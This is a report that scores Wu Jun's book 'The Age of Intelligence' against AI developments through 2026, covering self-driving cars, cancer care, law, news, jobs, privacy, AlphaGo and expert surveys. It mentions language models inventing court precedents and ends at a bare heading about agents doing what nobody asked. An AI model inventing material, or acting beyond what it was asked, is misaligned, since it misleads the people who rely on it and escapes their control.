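# Wu Jun's "The Age of Intelligence" (2016): its forecasts compared with AI since ChatGPT

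## The book, its two editions and how its forecasts are scored

*The Age of Intelligence* (《智能时代》) is a popular Chinese book on big data and artificial intelligence by Wu Jun (吴军), a computer scientist turned investor. CITIC Press, a state-owned publisher in Beijing, brought out the first edition in 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a heavily revised one in 2020. Wu argues that machines that learn from large amounts of data will remake most industries and cost many people their jobs, but that people will keep control of them. He calls this change the intelligence revolution (智能革命) and ranks it with the industrial revolutions of steam and electricity.

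Wu's research was in speech recognition and language processing. After a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, he joined Google in 2002, where he worked on search spam and wrote search algorithms for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. From 2010 to 2012 he was a vice-president at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, where he ran search, maps and search advertising. He then returned to Google for two years to lead work on automatic question answering, and in 2014 he co-founded the venture firm Amino Capital. These dates come from the *Contact Info* page of SVIEF, a Silicon Valley forum that Wu chairs, which also lists him as a director of CITIC Press. He had a large audience well before the book. The posts he wrote for Google between 2006 and 2010 had more than two million followers, according to Margins' author profile, *吴军*.

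### The 2016 book

In its sales copy for the 2020 edition of Wu's *智能时代*, the publisher CITIC, of which Wu is a director, says the first edition had a million readers. The book came out in Taiwan in November 2016 as *超級智能時代* (Wu, 2016), "The Age of Super-Intelligence". According to its subtitle, the top 2% will control the world and the intelligence revolution will discard the other 98%. Wu uses 2% as the share of people who join a technological revolution early and gain from it. In a round-up of good books of 2016 in Science and Technology Daily (2017), the reviewer Lu Xinzhi asked how the 98% were supposed to feel about this and called "intelligence" the buzzword of the year.

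The buzz was partly due to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Wu writes in the preface that the win marked the arrival of the age of machine intelligence. He points out that it came sixty years, a full cycle of the traditional Chinese calendar, after the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched artificial intelligence as a field of research. He also notes that Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organisers, died in 2016. Wu stresses how few people expected AlphaGo's victory. Nie Weiping, the senior figure in Chinese Go, had thought a machine could not beat a human champion, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive, had not believed AlphaGo would win.

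After the match, though, plenty of people drew the same conclusion as Wu. Liu Zhiyuan (2016) described AlphaGo's victory as the mark of the AI age, in almost the same words as Wu, in *人工智能时代来临，拥抱还是拒绝*, a review of a different AI book in a Chinese science journal.

### From problems of intelligence to problems of data

Nearly all of Wu's forecasts rest on one argument about why AI began to work. Wu says early researchers studied how people solve a problem and tried to make a machine do the same. He calls them the bird-flight school (鸟飞派), comparing them to people who tried to fly by copying birds' flapping wings. He writes that artificial intelligence is not a cleverer human being, just as an aeroplane is not a bird that flies higher.

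The alternative is the data-driven method, which means solving a task by fitting a statistical model to many examples instead of writing rules or copying human reasoning. Speech recognition, Wu's old field, went this way early. A bird-flight system would need rules of phonetics and grammar. A data-driven one needs a large stock of recordings with transcripts. From these, engineers estimate how probable each sound A is given a string of words W, and how probable each string of words is in the first place. Faced with a new recording, the machine picks the W that makes

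P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. Nothing in the procedure requires the machine to understand the sentence. The second factor, P(W), is a language model, a model that gives the probability of a sequence of words, and the systems behind ChatGPT are enormously larger descendants of it. Wu's phrase for the general move is turning a problem of intelligence into a problem of data (变智能问题为数据问题).

The next step concerns causes. Science since Newton has mostly tried to explain an event by finding what produced it. Wu argues that where nobody can establish the cause, correlation can to some extent take its place, because data remove uncertainty. He borrows the idea of entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of information, where the uncertainty of an outcome X is

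H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose a shopkeeper knows only that half of all visitors will buy something. The uncertainty about the next visitor is one bit. If nine out of ten visitors from a certain website buy, the uncertainty for those visitors falls to about 0.47 bits. The shopkeeper can use this to stock the shelves better without knowing why those visitors buy. When two things are statistically dependent, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average, whichever causes the other and even if neither does.

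This is mathematically sound, but a correlation holds only as long as the conditions behind it do, and it is a poor guide to what will happen if someone changes them. Google's Flu Trends is the standard example. It estimated influenza from search queries, greatly overestimated it in the winter of 2012–13, and closed in 2015. Wu's qualifications ("to some extent", and only where the cause is unknown) allow for this problem, but he does not always apply them in his forecasts.

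Wu's theory requires data, mathematical models, and hardware that can run the models on the data. Deep learning, which fits networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, supplied the models. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, supplied the hardware. Wu credits it with improving processor performance more than a hundred million times in half a century, but warns in a later chapter that it is nearing its limit while the amount of data is still growing rapidly.

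Wu's account relies heavily on hardware, so it is odd that he played down its cost. In an interview with Chang (2019), in *The Advance of China's IT Market*, he argued that AI does not need much financing and that too much investment often goes to waste. That view has held up about as badly as anything he said in the period, since the companies that build large language models now raise and spend tens of billions of dollars, most of it on computing.

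The thesis has held up very well, but Wu did not discover it. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of AI in those fields, describes the years since 2000 in much the same terms, as a period when general methods with ever more resources came to outperform specialized ones by a wide margin. It also quotes the McKinsey Global Institute touting big data in 2011 as the next frontier for innovation and productivity. Engineers at Google would have found Wu's argument familiar by 2016. He added a clear account in Chinese for general readers, published the year before the AI books by Kai-Fu Lee and Baidu's founder Li Yanhong that Xing (2017) reported on in *Shaping a smart world*.

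### What changed in 2020

CITIC says in its sales copy that the revision added or changed more than 60% of the text. The 2020 edition has nine chapters in four parts. The first part covers data, machine intelligence and deep learning, and the second covers the change in thinking and its use in business. The third covers technical obstacles and what Wu calls super-intelligence. The fourth covers industries and society, with sections on the loss of privacy and the loss of jobs.

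The third part has the most obvious updates. Wu describes future society as a single organism in which AI is the brain, the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) is the nervous system, 5G mobile networks are the outlying nerves, and blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, carries the signals. He calls this super-intelligence (超级智能), whereas most writers on AI use the word for a machine that surpasses people. The Taiwan edition already had the word in its title in 2016, but its blurb doesn't mention 5G, connected objects or blockchain. Wu's interest in ledgers may come from a worry about privacy between the two editions. He told Chang that companies ought to track data as banks track deposits, recording where each item came from and where it went.

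Scoring depends heavily on which sentences date from 2016, because anyone writing in 2020 had an easier job. Between the editions, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI released GPT-2. Wu signed the preface in January 2020, but most of it must have been written in 2016. In it he refers to AlphaGo's progress over "the past few months" and predicts that soon no human master will be able to play against it, although AlphaGo had already beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

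The Taiwan edition is the best check on the rest, because its publisher's blurb dates from 2016 and summarises several of the main claims. A reader's August 2018 review of that edition helps check one more claim.

| Claim | Evidence from the first edition | Place in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's win opens a new age | Taiwan blurb | Preface |
| Existing industry + intelligent technology = new industry | Taiwan blurb, with "artificial intelligence" as the second term | Chapter 8 |
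| Only 2% of people will come out ahead | Taiwan subtitle; Science and Technology Daily | Chapter 9 |
| Machines will not control people, though their makers can | Taiwan blurb | Preface |
| Probability replaces a mechanical view of the world | A reader's paraphrase | Chapter 4 |
| Bird-flight school; intelligence as a data problem; the three ingredients | None for the wording | Chapters 2 and 3 |
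| Society as a super-intelligent organism | None | Chapter 7 |

This report labels a forecast "first edition" only where there is evidence of this kind, and "2020 edition" otherwise. This is probably unfair to Wu in places, because some passages known only from the 2020 text may well have been in the original. But mistaking a later addition for an original passage would be worse, since it would credit him with foreseeing things that had already happened.

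### The scoring rule

Forecasting tournaments usually ask for probabilities and score them by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Wu gives no probabilities, so a coarser method has to do. It starts from the claim as he made it, with its edition and its deadline, if any. The next job is to turn the claim into something that could turn out false, and to compare that with the state of the world in December 2026. The grades are:

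- Borne out: the testable version has come true, and on time if Wu set a time.
- Partly borne out: Wu had the direction right but missed on size, speed or scope.
- Not borne out: the deadline has passed without the event or, where there was no deadline, things have gone the other way.
- Not yet due: the claim concerns a later date, or a change that Wu himself placed far off.
- Too vague to score: two reasonable people could look at the same facts and give opposite grades.

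A forecast that scores well earns little credit if it was already common opinion when Wu wrote it, and much of what he forecast was. On the Chinese book site Douban (2014), the blurb for *The Second Machine Age*, an American bestseller of 2014, already described machines diagnosing disease more accurately than doctors and large data sets transforming retail. Don Tapscott's 1995 book had forecast digital medicine, upheaval in publishing, the loss of privacy and fewer jobs in many industries, as Zheng Yuchuan (2016) recounts in *网络智能时代的转型路线图*. Zheng judged that all of these predictions had come true, which shows that broad forecasts tend to look accurate in hindsight.

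The formula "existing industry + intelligent technology = new industry" dates from the first edition and has no deadline. Wu explains that some new industries will appear, but that most of the change will come from rebuilding old ones, which will survive and do better. Nothing could count against this if any useful software makes an industry "new", and the examples in the Taiwan blurb suggest a reading nearly that loose. One is computer-controlled drip irrigation in Israel, a technology that goes back decades. Another is the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team that used data analysis and won 73 of its 82 games in the 2015–16 season, though basketball did not become a new industry. The third is Tesla, which the blurb says employed no production-line workers, when in fact it had thousands at its California factory. All three examples predate the book's publication, so they illustrate the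 formula but don't test it.

Wu's formula is too vague to score as he stated it. A scorer could tighten it to say that by 2026 most firms in farming, medicine and law would use machine learning in their core work, with a measurable effect on costs or quality, but the scorer would be inventing the date, the threshold and the measure. Even if the formula has come true, Wu deserves little credit for it, because a claim with no date or size could hardly have failed, and Tapscott and others had made it first. His narrower claims about how it applies to particular professions can be graded one by one.

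Some of Wu's forecasts are specific. In the 5G chapter of the 2020 edition, he dismisses plans to cover the world with communications satellites as a repeat of Iridium, Motorola's failed network of 66 satellites. He cites narrow bandwidth, slow links between satellites and interference from the weather, and argues that tens of thousands of satellites could not compete with the 6.5 million ground stations China had in 2018. He adds that a person's attitude to such schemes is a test of scientific literacy. His comparison of capacity still holds, and city dwellers still connect through ground stations. But his commercial judgement was wrong, since SpaceX's Starlink had millions of paying subscribers by 2025. Opinion was divided at the time. Investors were putting large sums into satellite constellations, but OneWeb, one of Starlink's main rivals, went bankrupt in March 2020. The forecast's grade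 is "not borne out", but the passage shows more about Wu's judgement than the formula does.

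## Forecasts on industries and jobs

Wu's forecasts for each industry rest on the idea that a machine can learn a job if enough examples of it have been recorded. In his preface to the 2020 edition, he lists work that computers had already begun to do, including medical diagnosis, reading and processing documents, writing news copy and driving cars. He also expects industries changed in this way to tailor their services more closely to each customer.

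### Cars and cancer

According to the 2020 sales copy, big data and machine intelligence will easily solve problems that once looked very hard, such as self-driving cars and personalised cancer treatment. Wu cites AlphaGo as evidence that the method would apply to other problems. Google trained it on several hundred thousand games between strong players, then had versions of it play each other more than ten million times. Wu points out that the algorithms were decades old and not specific to Go, and that many of them had already worked for speech, translation and images.

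In 2016 the Taiwan edition's blurb described the self-driving car as already here, with Tesla as the example. Tesla was then selling driver assistance that needed a person to watch the road. Removing the need for that person took most of another decade, partly because a car company can't learn from a million real crashes the way a Go program can learn from a million lost games.

Driverless taxis are now a real business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave more than 14 million paid rides in 2025 with about 2,500 cars. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Both services had roughly tripled in a year from a small base, so their 2026 totals are probably much higher. But China's transport ministry counts more than 800 million ride-hailing trips a month, so Apollo Go's share was roughly one trip in a thousand.

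The safety record looks good. In Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, an investor says Waymo's self-driving cars have 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Sequoia has invested in Waymo, and Waymo's own figures to September 2025 imply a number closer to 11. Wu's forecast (first edition) is partly borne out. He set no date, whereas Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel by 2021 and missed that deadline.

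Cancer is harder, because a doctor can treat a given tumour only once and may wait years to learn whether the treatment worked. By Wu's reasoning, records from many patients should show which treatment suits which tumour, even if nobody can fully explain why. The idea predates his 2016 book. In January 2015 the drug company Roche paid more than $1 billion for about half of Foundation Medicine, a loss-making firm whose main asset was its data on tumours, according to Nautilus' *How Big Data Can Help Fight Cancer* (2015).

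Progress has been slow. Haslam, Kim and Prasad (2021) estimated that 13.6% of American cancer patients were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes in 2020, up from 5.1% in 2006, and that only about 7% would respond to one. The closest thing to Wu's vision is a vaccine from Moderna and Merck. Technicians sequence a patient's tumour, an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise, and the companies make a vaccine for that patient alone. In a small trial of 157 people with melanoma, adding the vaccine to a standard drug cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49% over five years.

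Diagnosis has gone better, as Wu's theory would suggest, since hospitals hold millions of labelled images. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, with two radiologists reading each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). Drug discovery is at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for a lung-disease drug. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity, while the placebo group lost some. Wu's forecast of personalised cancer treatment (2020 edition) has partly come true, but he was badly wrong to use the words "make short work of".

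### Law, news and factories

The Taiwan blurb lists lawyers, reporters and editors among those whose work will change, so these forecasts date from the first edition. Law is mostly text, and junior lawyers spend much of their time reading it. Thomson Reuters's *Generative AI in Professional Services Report* (2025) found that 26% of legal organisations were actively using generative AI, up from 14% a year earlier. Even so, American law graduates of 2024 had record employment. Because language models predict plausible text, they also produce plausible precedents that don't exist. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases involving invented material. Wu's forecast is partly borne out, since most legal organisations were still not actively using generative AI in 2025.

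Automated news had already begun when Wu's book came out. The Associated Press was publishing company earnings reports written by software in 2014, and Tencent, Wu's former employer, had a program writing financial news in 2015. Those programs mostly filled in templates, while language models can draft almost anything. In a survey of about 1,000 British journalists, Thurman and colleagues (2025) found that 56% used AI for work at least weekly. Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles from American newspapers and judged about 9% to be at least partly machine-written, usually without telling readers.

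Wu also thought the old industries would do better, and in journalism that looks wrong. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked Americans' browsing and found that they clicked a search result in 8% of Google visits that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. News sites funded by advertising need those clicks. Journalism has taken on a new form, as Wu forecast, without becoming more prosperous, though newspapers were losing money long before ChatGPT.

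The Taiwan blurb mistakenly cites Tesla as an example of a factory without line workers. Tesla tried to automate its assembly line heavily, but in 2018 Elon Musk called the excess a mistake and said humans were underrated. The company had about 125,000 employees at the end of 2024. China has come closer to factories without line workers. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Xiaomi, whose founder Lei Jun endorsed Wu's book, runs a largely automated phone factory in Beijing with a stated capacity of ten million handsets a year. But many industrial robots still repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so counting them overstates the role of machine learning. The description of factories without line workers does not fit the industry as a whole, and the looser claim that factories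 would take on a "new form" is too vague to score.

Wu was more accurate about how all these trades would get their AI. He expected specialised companies to supply it to everyone else like water or electricity, leaving customers to work out what to do with it (2020 edition). Law firms and newsrooms now rent models in this way, although cloud computing had already made the comparison with utilities familiar. He was less accurate about who the suppliers would be. One reader of the first edition understood him to mean that Google, Facebook and Amazon had a nearly insurmountable lead because of the data they had accumulated. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it built ChatGPT, and relied largely on text from the public web.

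### A society without privacy

The 2020 edition has a section on a "society without privacy" (无隐私社会). The forecast fits Wu's picture of society as an organism with sensors for nerves. The network works better as it records more, but people can hide less. The correlations Wu puts his faith in make the problem worse, because a company can use them to infer what a person never disclosed. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

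Chinese law has since moved toward protecting privacy. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, and rules limiting the use of facial recognition followed in 2025, though neither does much to restrain the state. Writers have been saying that privacy is over for half a century. The forecast of "no privacy" is too vague to score because it gives no measure. Read literally, it is false, since people still keep secrets, but if it means only "less than before", it could hardly have failed.

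### Half a century of upheaval

Wu begins his argument about jobs with history. According to the blurb for the Taiwan edition, every technological revolution brings half a century of turmoil, and the way to avoid being a victim is to join the 2% who benefit.

The first industrial revolution fits the fifty-year figure quite well. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. After that, wages began to catch up. The 2% figure fits this history poorly, because the eventual gains went to most of the population. Avent makes this point in *The third great wave* about the first two industrial revolutions, which ruined many workers but created new work on a mass scale, though he thinks the digital revolution may prove more divisive. In Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, the economist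 Kenneth Rogoff likewise finds no sharply rising trend in unemployment over two centuries of innovation, but he allows for long and painful adjustment.

Wu's half-century, counted from 2016, runs to 2066, so this forecast cannot be judged yet. The publisher's blurb also repeats a World Economic Forum forecast that five million jobs would disappear by 2020. The Forum meant a net loss across 15 large economies, equal to less than 0.3% of their roughly 1.86 billion workers. Employment was growing before the pandemic distorted the figures, and the United States alone added more than eight million jobs between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019, so the Forum's forecast was not borne out.

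### Where the 2% comes from

In his chapter on future society, Wu writes that in every technological revolution a person, company or country can either join the wave and become part of the leading 2%, or hesitate and lose out. He gives no count to support the figure. The same percentage is unlikely to apply to people, companies and countries, and 2% of the world's countries is about four.

Sources also differ on what the 2% get. They control the world in the Taiwan edition's subtitle, benefit in the blurb, and are the winners in Lu Xinzhi's review in Science and Technology Daily. It is plausible that a small minority will own most of the new wealth, but a small minority owned most of the old wealth too. The history above counts heavily against the claim that only 2% of people will end up better off. If the 2% are the people who join early, that share has already been exceeded. OpenAI reported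 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024, more than 2% of humanity, and most of them do not have the control the subtitle describes.

The 2% is too vague to score, and it works better as a sales pitch than as a forecast. A proper test would name a group and a measure, such as whether more than 2% of workers have higher real incomes in 2036 than in 2016 because of AI. Even then, economists would struggle to separate AI from everything else that affects pay. Kai-Fu Lee, who endorsed the Taiwan edition, made a prediction that is easier to check. In 2017 he and a co-author predicted that AI would replace about half of all jobs in the near future, those needing less than five seconds of thought, according to China Daily. Nothing close to that has happened.

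### What has happened to employment

Americans on average put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, a higher estimate than during the financial crisis of 2007–09, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), which also notes that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In their first paper on the question, in 2025, the three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same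 month, so that firm-wide cuts would not explain the difference. They found a gap of 13%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

This design can't rule out every other cause. Firms had over-hired programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. If a firm responded by cutting junior programmers and keeping junior accountants, some of those cuts would look like an effect of AI.

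Studies elsewhere agree only in part. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true, because a firm with 1,000 staff that normally hires 50 beginners a year and cuts that by a fifth would have only 1% fewer staff after a year, which is easy to miss. Statistics Canada's results are harder to attribute to AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a weak market for beginners generally, though AI could still have made it worse in some occupations.

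*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official pay records. It found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects above 1%. Its data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much work unaided.

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022) studied industrial robots in China rather than language models. They followed the same families over several years and found that exposure to robots cut employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%, with the losses concentrated among the less educated. This evidence fits Wu's forecasts best, since most people think of factory work when they talk about repetitive jobs.

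Together, these studies support a fairly narrow effect so far, with fewer openings for beginners in office jobs exposed to AI and losses for less educated workers where employers adopt robots. None of them shows anything like 98% of people losing out.

### Creative and repetitive work

Wu writes in the preface (2020 edition) that the future belongs to creative people, including computer scientists, and not to those who do repetitive work with a skill they have mastered. Computer scientists turned out to be a poor example. In their 2025 paper, the Stanford economists found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

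Other creative work has suffered too. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that postings on a large freelance site for jobs such as writing and coding fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image creation fell 17% by the same comparison after image generators appeared. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) lists dishwashers, whose work is among the most repetitive, as having no tasks exposed to language models.

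Wu's own theory explains this better than his career advice does. If machines learn from examples, the vulnerable jobs are those that have left a large, readable record of finished work. Programmers and illustrators have put billions of lines of code and a great many pictures online. Dishwashing has no comparable record, and a language model cannot do physical work. The theory may also explain why beginners are hit first. Most of what they know is in textbooks, which the models were trained on, while experienced workers rely more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

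In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), Lee shifts the division in roughly this direction. He expects AI to have the advantage in every field that involves data, and people to keep their value in intuition, emotional connection and personal contact. That fits the evidence better than Wu's division, although "every field that involves data" includes nearly all office work. Wu's claim was partly right. Repetitive skilled work, including customer service, has lost ground, but creative work has not been as safe as he promised.

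### 5G and satellites

Wu based his failed forecast about satellites on an argument about capacity. Everyone within range of a transmitter shares its bandwidth, so shrinking a cell's radius from a kilometre to 100 metres cuts the number of people sharing it from about 10,000 to 100. A satellite spreads its bandwidth over a huge area. Wu also thought Iridium had failed because it went against a long trend towards sending more information per unit of energy.

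Wu compared satellites with ground networks under the conditions where satellites are weakest. Starlink, which reported ten million active customers in February 2026, largely avoids the problem by selling to homes, ships and aircraft that good ground networks don't reach, where few people share each beam. It also uses a dish instead of a phone's small antenna, laser links between satellites, and reusable rockets that make launches cheaper.

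He was also too hopeful about 5G. He expected that with base stations 200 to 300 metres apart, most homes would drop their separate internet connection and use the mobile network for everything. Millions of American households have done so, but in China, which has the most 5G base stations, fixed broadband lines grew from about 450 million in 2019 to 670 million in 2024.

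## Forecasts on machine intelligence and human control

Wu expected machines to take over much human work, but he wasn't worried that they would one day control people. In the preface to the 2020 edition, he mocks that fear with the Chinese idiom about a man from Qi who worried that the sky would fall. He attributes the fear to a lack of understanding of machine intelligence.

### What Wu did and did not claim

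"The Age of Intelligence" makes three claims that are easily confused: that machines reach intelligent results in a different way from human thought, that strong AI (a machine with general intellectual ability at or above the human level) is not in prospect, and that machines will not control people, though the makers of those machines can.

Wu writes that AlphaGo won because "machines acquire intelligence differently from people" (机器获得智能的方式和人类不同), through big data and clever algorithms rather than logical reasoning. He also writes that "machines will not control people" (机器不会控制人类), but that the people who make intelligent machines can.

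Wu takes no position on strong AI in the preface, the chapter summaries or the long published extract on 5G, so these contain no forecast about it to grade. Other Chinese writers of the time did discuss it. William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, defined the singularity in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory", 2015) as the point when machines reach strong AI and surpass people, and asked whether the idea was science or junk.

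Wu's other claims don't imply a view on strong AI either. Machines that work differently from people could still outperform them, just as an aeroplane flies faster than a bird without flying like one. One passage even points towards strong AI. Wu writes that machines were bound to beat people at every board game eventually, because computing power grows exponentially while human intelligence grows linearly at best. He applies this argument only to board games, but it would work equally well for other tasks.

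Wu's use of "super-intelligence" for a connected society adds to the confusion. Müller and Bostrom used the word in its usual sense in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligent machines less than 30 years after machines that could do most human jobs. A city could be super-intelligent in Wu's sense without containing any machine cleverer than its residents. Wu's picture of society as an organism (2020 edition) is too vague to score, but blockchain has not become the carrier of signals he described, and most connected devices still send their data to an ordinary company database.

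### How AlphaGo won

Wu's account of AlphaGo is the best evidence of what he meant by a different route. The program learned from human games and from games against itself how to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, it combined this estimate with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible continuations instead of all of them.

The search works by trying one line of play after another and keeping a tally. At each position in a line, the program picks the move with the highest value of

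Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the lines that have already gone through that move, N is the number of those lines, and P is a second network's estimate of how likely a strong player would be to choose the move. The factor c sets how much the search explores. If c is 1, a move with P = 0.4 starts with a bonus of 0.4, which falls to 0.04 after nine tries. The search therefore tries promising moves early, then keeps returning to them only if their results are good.

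Wu leaves out the network that supplies P and credits the search with most of the narrowing of options. *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, an essay written after the match, describes both networks, one judging positions and the other selecting moves. The omission matters because Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search since 2006 without threatening the best professionals. The learned networks accounted for the improvement, which supports Wu's general argument better than his emphasis on search does.

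AlphaGo learned from far more games than a human player does. According to a note in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

### AlphaGo Zero and language models

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It began with the rules and random play. For each position, the tree search produced a set of move probabilities π that was better than the network's own first guess p. DeepMind then adjusted the network to reduce

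(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result. (The full formula has another small term that discourages extreme values.) A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

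Wu's preface attributes AlphaGo's "so-called intelligence" to the human games Google fed it, but AlphaGo Zero showed that those games were unnecessary. He signed the preface more than two years after AlphaGo Zero appeared but doesn't mention it there. One could defend Wu by saying that self-play also produces data, and 4.9 million games is still about a hundred times Lee's lifetime total. But then a company no longer has to collect the data, because a computer can generate it, provided the rules are exact and the winner is clear.

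Large language models fit Wu's account better. They need enormous amounts of human writing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child has heard something like 100 million words by the early teens. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as model size, the amount of training text and computing power increased, and that the details of network design mattered much less. This is close to Wu's view that data and computing power matter most.

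More recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo Zero was. This method rewards a model for its results instead of having it imitate examples. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and many of the steps look like logical reasoning. Wu's contrast between data and reasoning has therefore held up less well than his contrast between machine and human learning, since a model can learn to reason by training on data.

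Wu's claim that machines reach intelligent results by a different route from humans (2020 edition) has proved correct, at least for how they learn. He deserves only modest credit, since he was largely describing existing systems. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram had made the same point in July 2015, in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, calling machines' methods "usually utterly different" from human ones.

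### What researchers expected in 2016

Wu gives no date for human-level AI, so his timing can't be tested. Machine-learning researchers did give dates in a survey soon after AlphaGo's win. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016.

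The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the chance of this happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

These dates varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondents. When the survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the 50% point rose to 122 years. The median was 28 years for researchers with a first degree from China and 76 for those with one from the United States. Forecasts changed little before Wu's revision. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a follow-up survey from late 2019, put the 50%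 point at 2060.

The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Some of them now have answers.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Met in 2020, on the standard set of 57 games |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
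| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Not yet met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 |

The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Researchers also expected AI to produce publishable mathematical research around 2059. AI systems had proved major open conjectures by late 2026, but the milestone also requires the machine to choose its own theorems.

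The researchers were too cautious about writing and mathematics and too hopeful about robots. Wu's theory explains this pattern the same way it explains why programmers are more exposed than dishwashers. AI also has an advantage in mathematics because a computer can check many answers with little computation. Wu didn't predict this pattern himself, though, and deriving it from his theory is much easier now than it was in 2016.

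The Go milestone is the most direct test of whether machines learn as people do, and no well-known program has reached it. Wu noticed that AlphaGo needed far more examples than a human player does, and that gap remains a decade later.

### Why Wu thought machines would stay under control

Wu argues that people needn't worry about control because AlphaGo's "soul" (灵魂) is the program that computer scientists wrote for it. He implicitly assumes that whoever writes a program controls what it does.

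But a few paragraphs earlier in the same preface, Wu says that AlphaGo's model for judging a position contains no hand-written rules and comes entirely from training on data. He can't rely on both statements as heavily as he does. The scientists wrote the training procedure and the search, and they set the goal of winning, but training produced the millions of numbers that AlphaGo uses to judge positions. Wu's own account of the fourth game shows the difference. He says Lee happened to expose a flaw in AlphaGo, which was certainly not a flaw that anyone had programmed.

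AlphaGo was harmless for the simpler reason that it could only choose a point on a board. That would have been a sound argument about AlphaGo, but it doesn't extend to systems that can do more.

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the match. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"), an essay in a Chinese science journal, called AlphaGo a new species that could keep evolving by itself, and suggested that deep learning was near or past the point where human intervention stops being decisive. Wu was right to reject such claims, because AlphaGo improved only when engineers ran its training.

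Wu was wrong to say that only the ignorant worried, because experts disagreed about the danger. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents thought an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI pointed to at least a moderately important problem. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Some respected experts did share Wu's view, including Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, who told Fortune China (2016) that fears of a future AI catastrophe were unrealistic.

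### Agents that did what nobody asked

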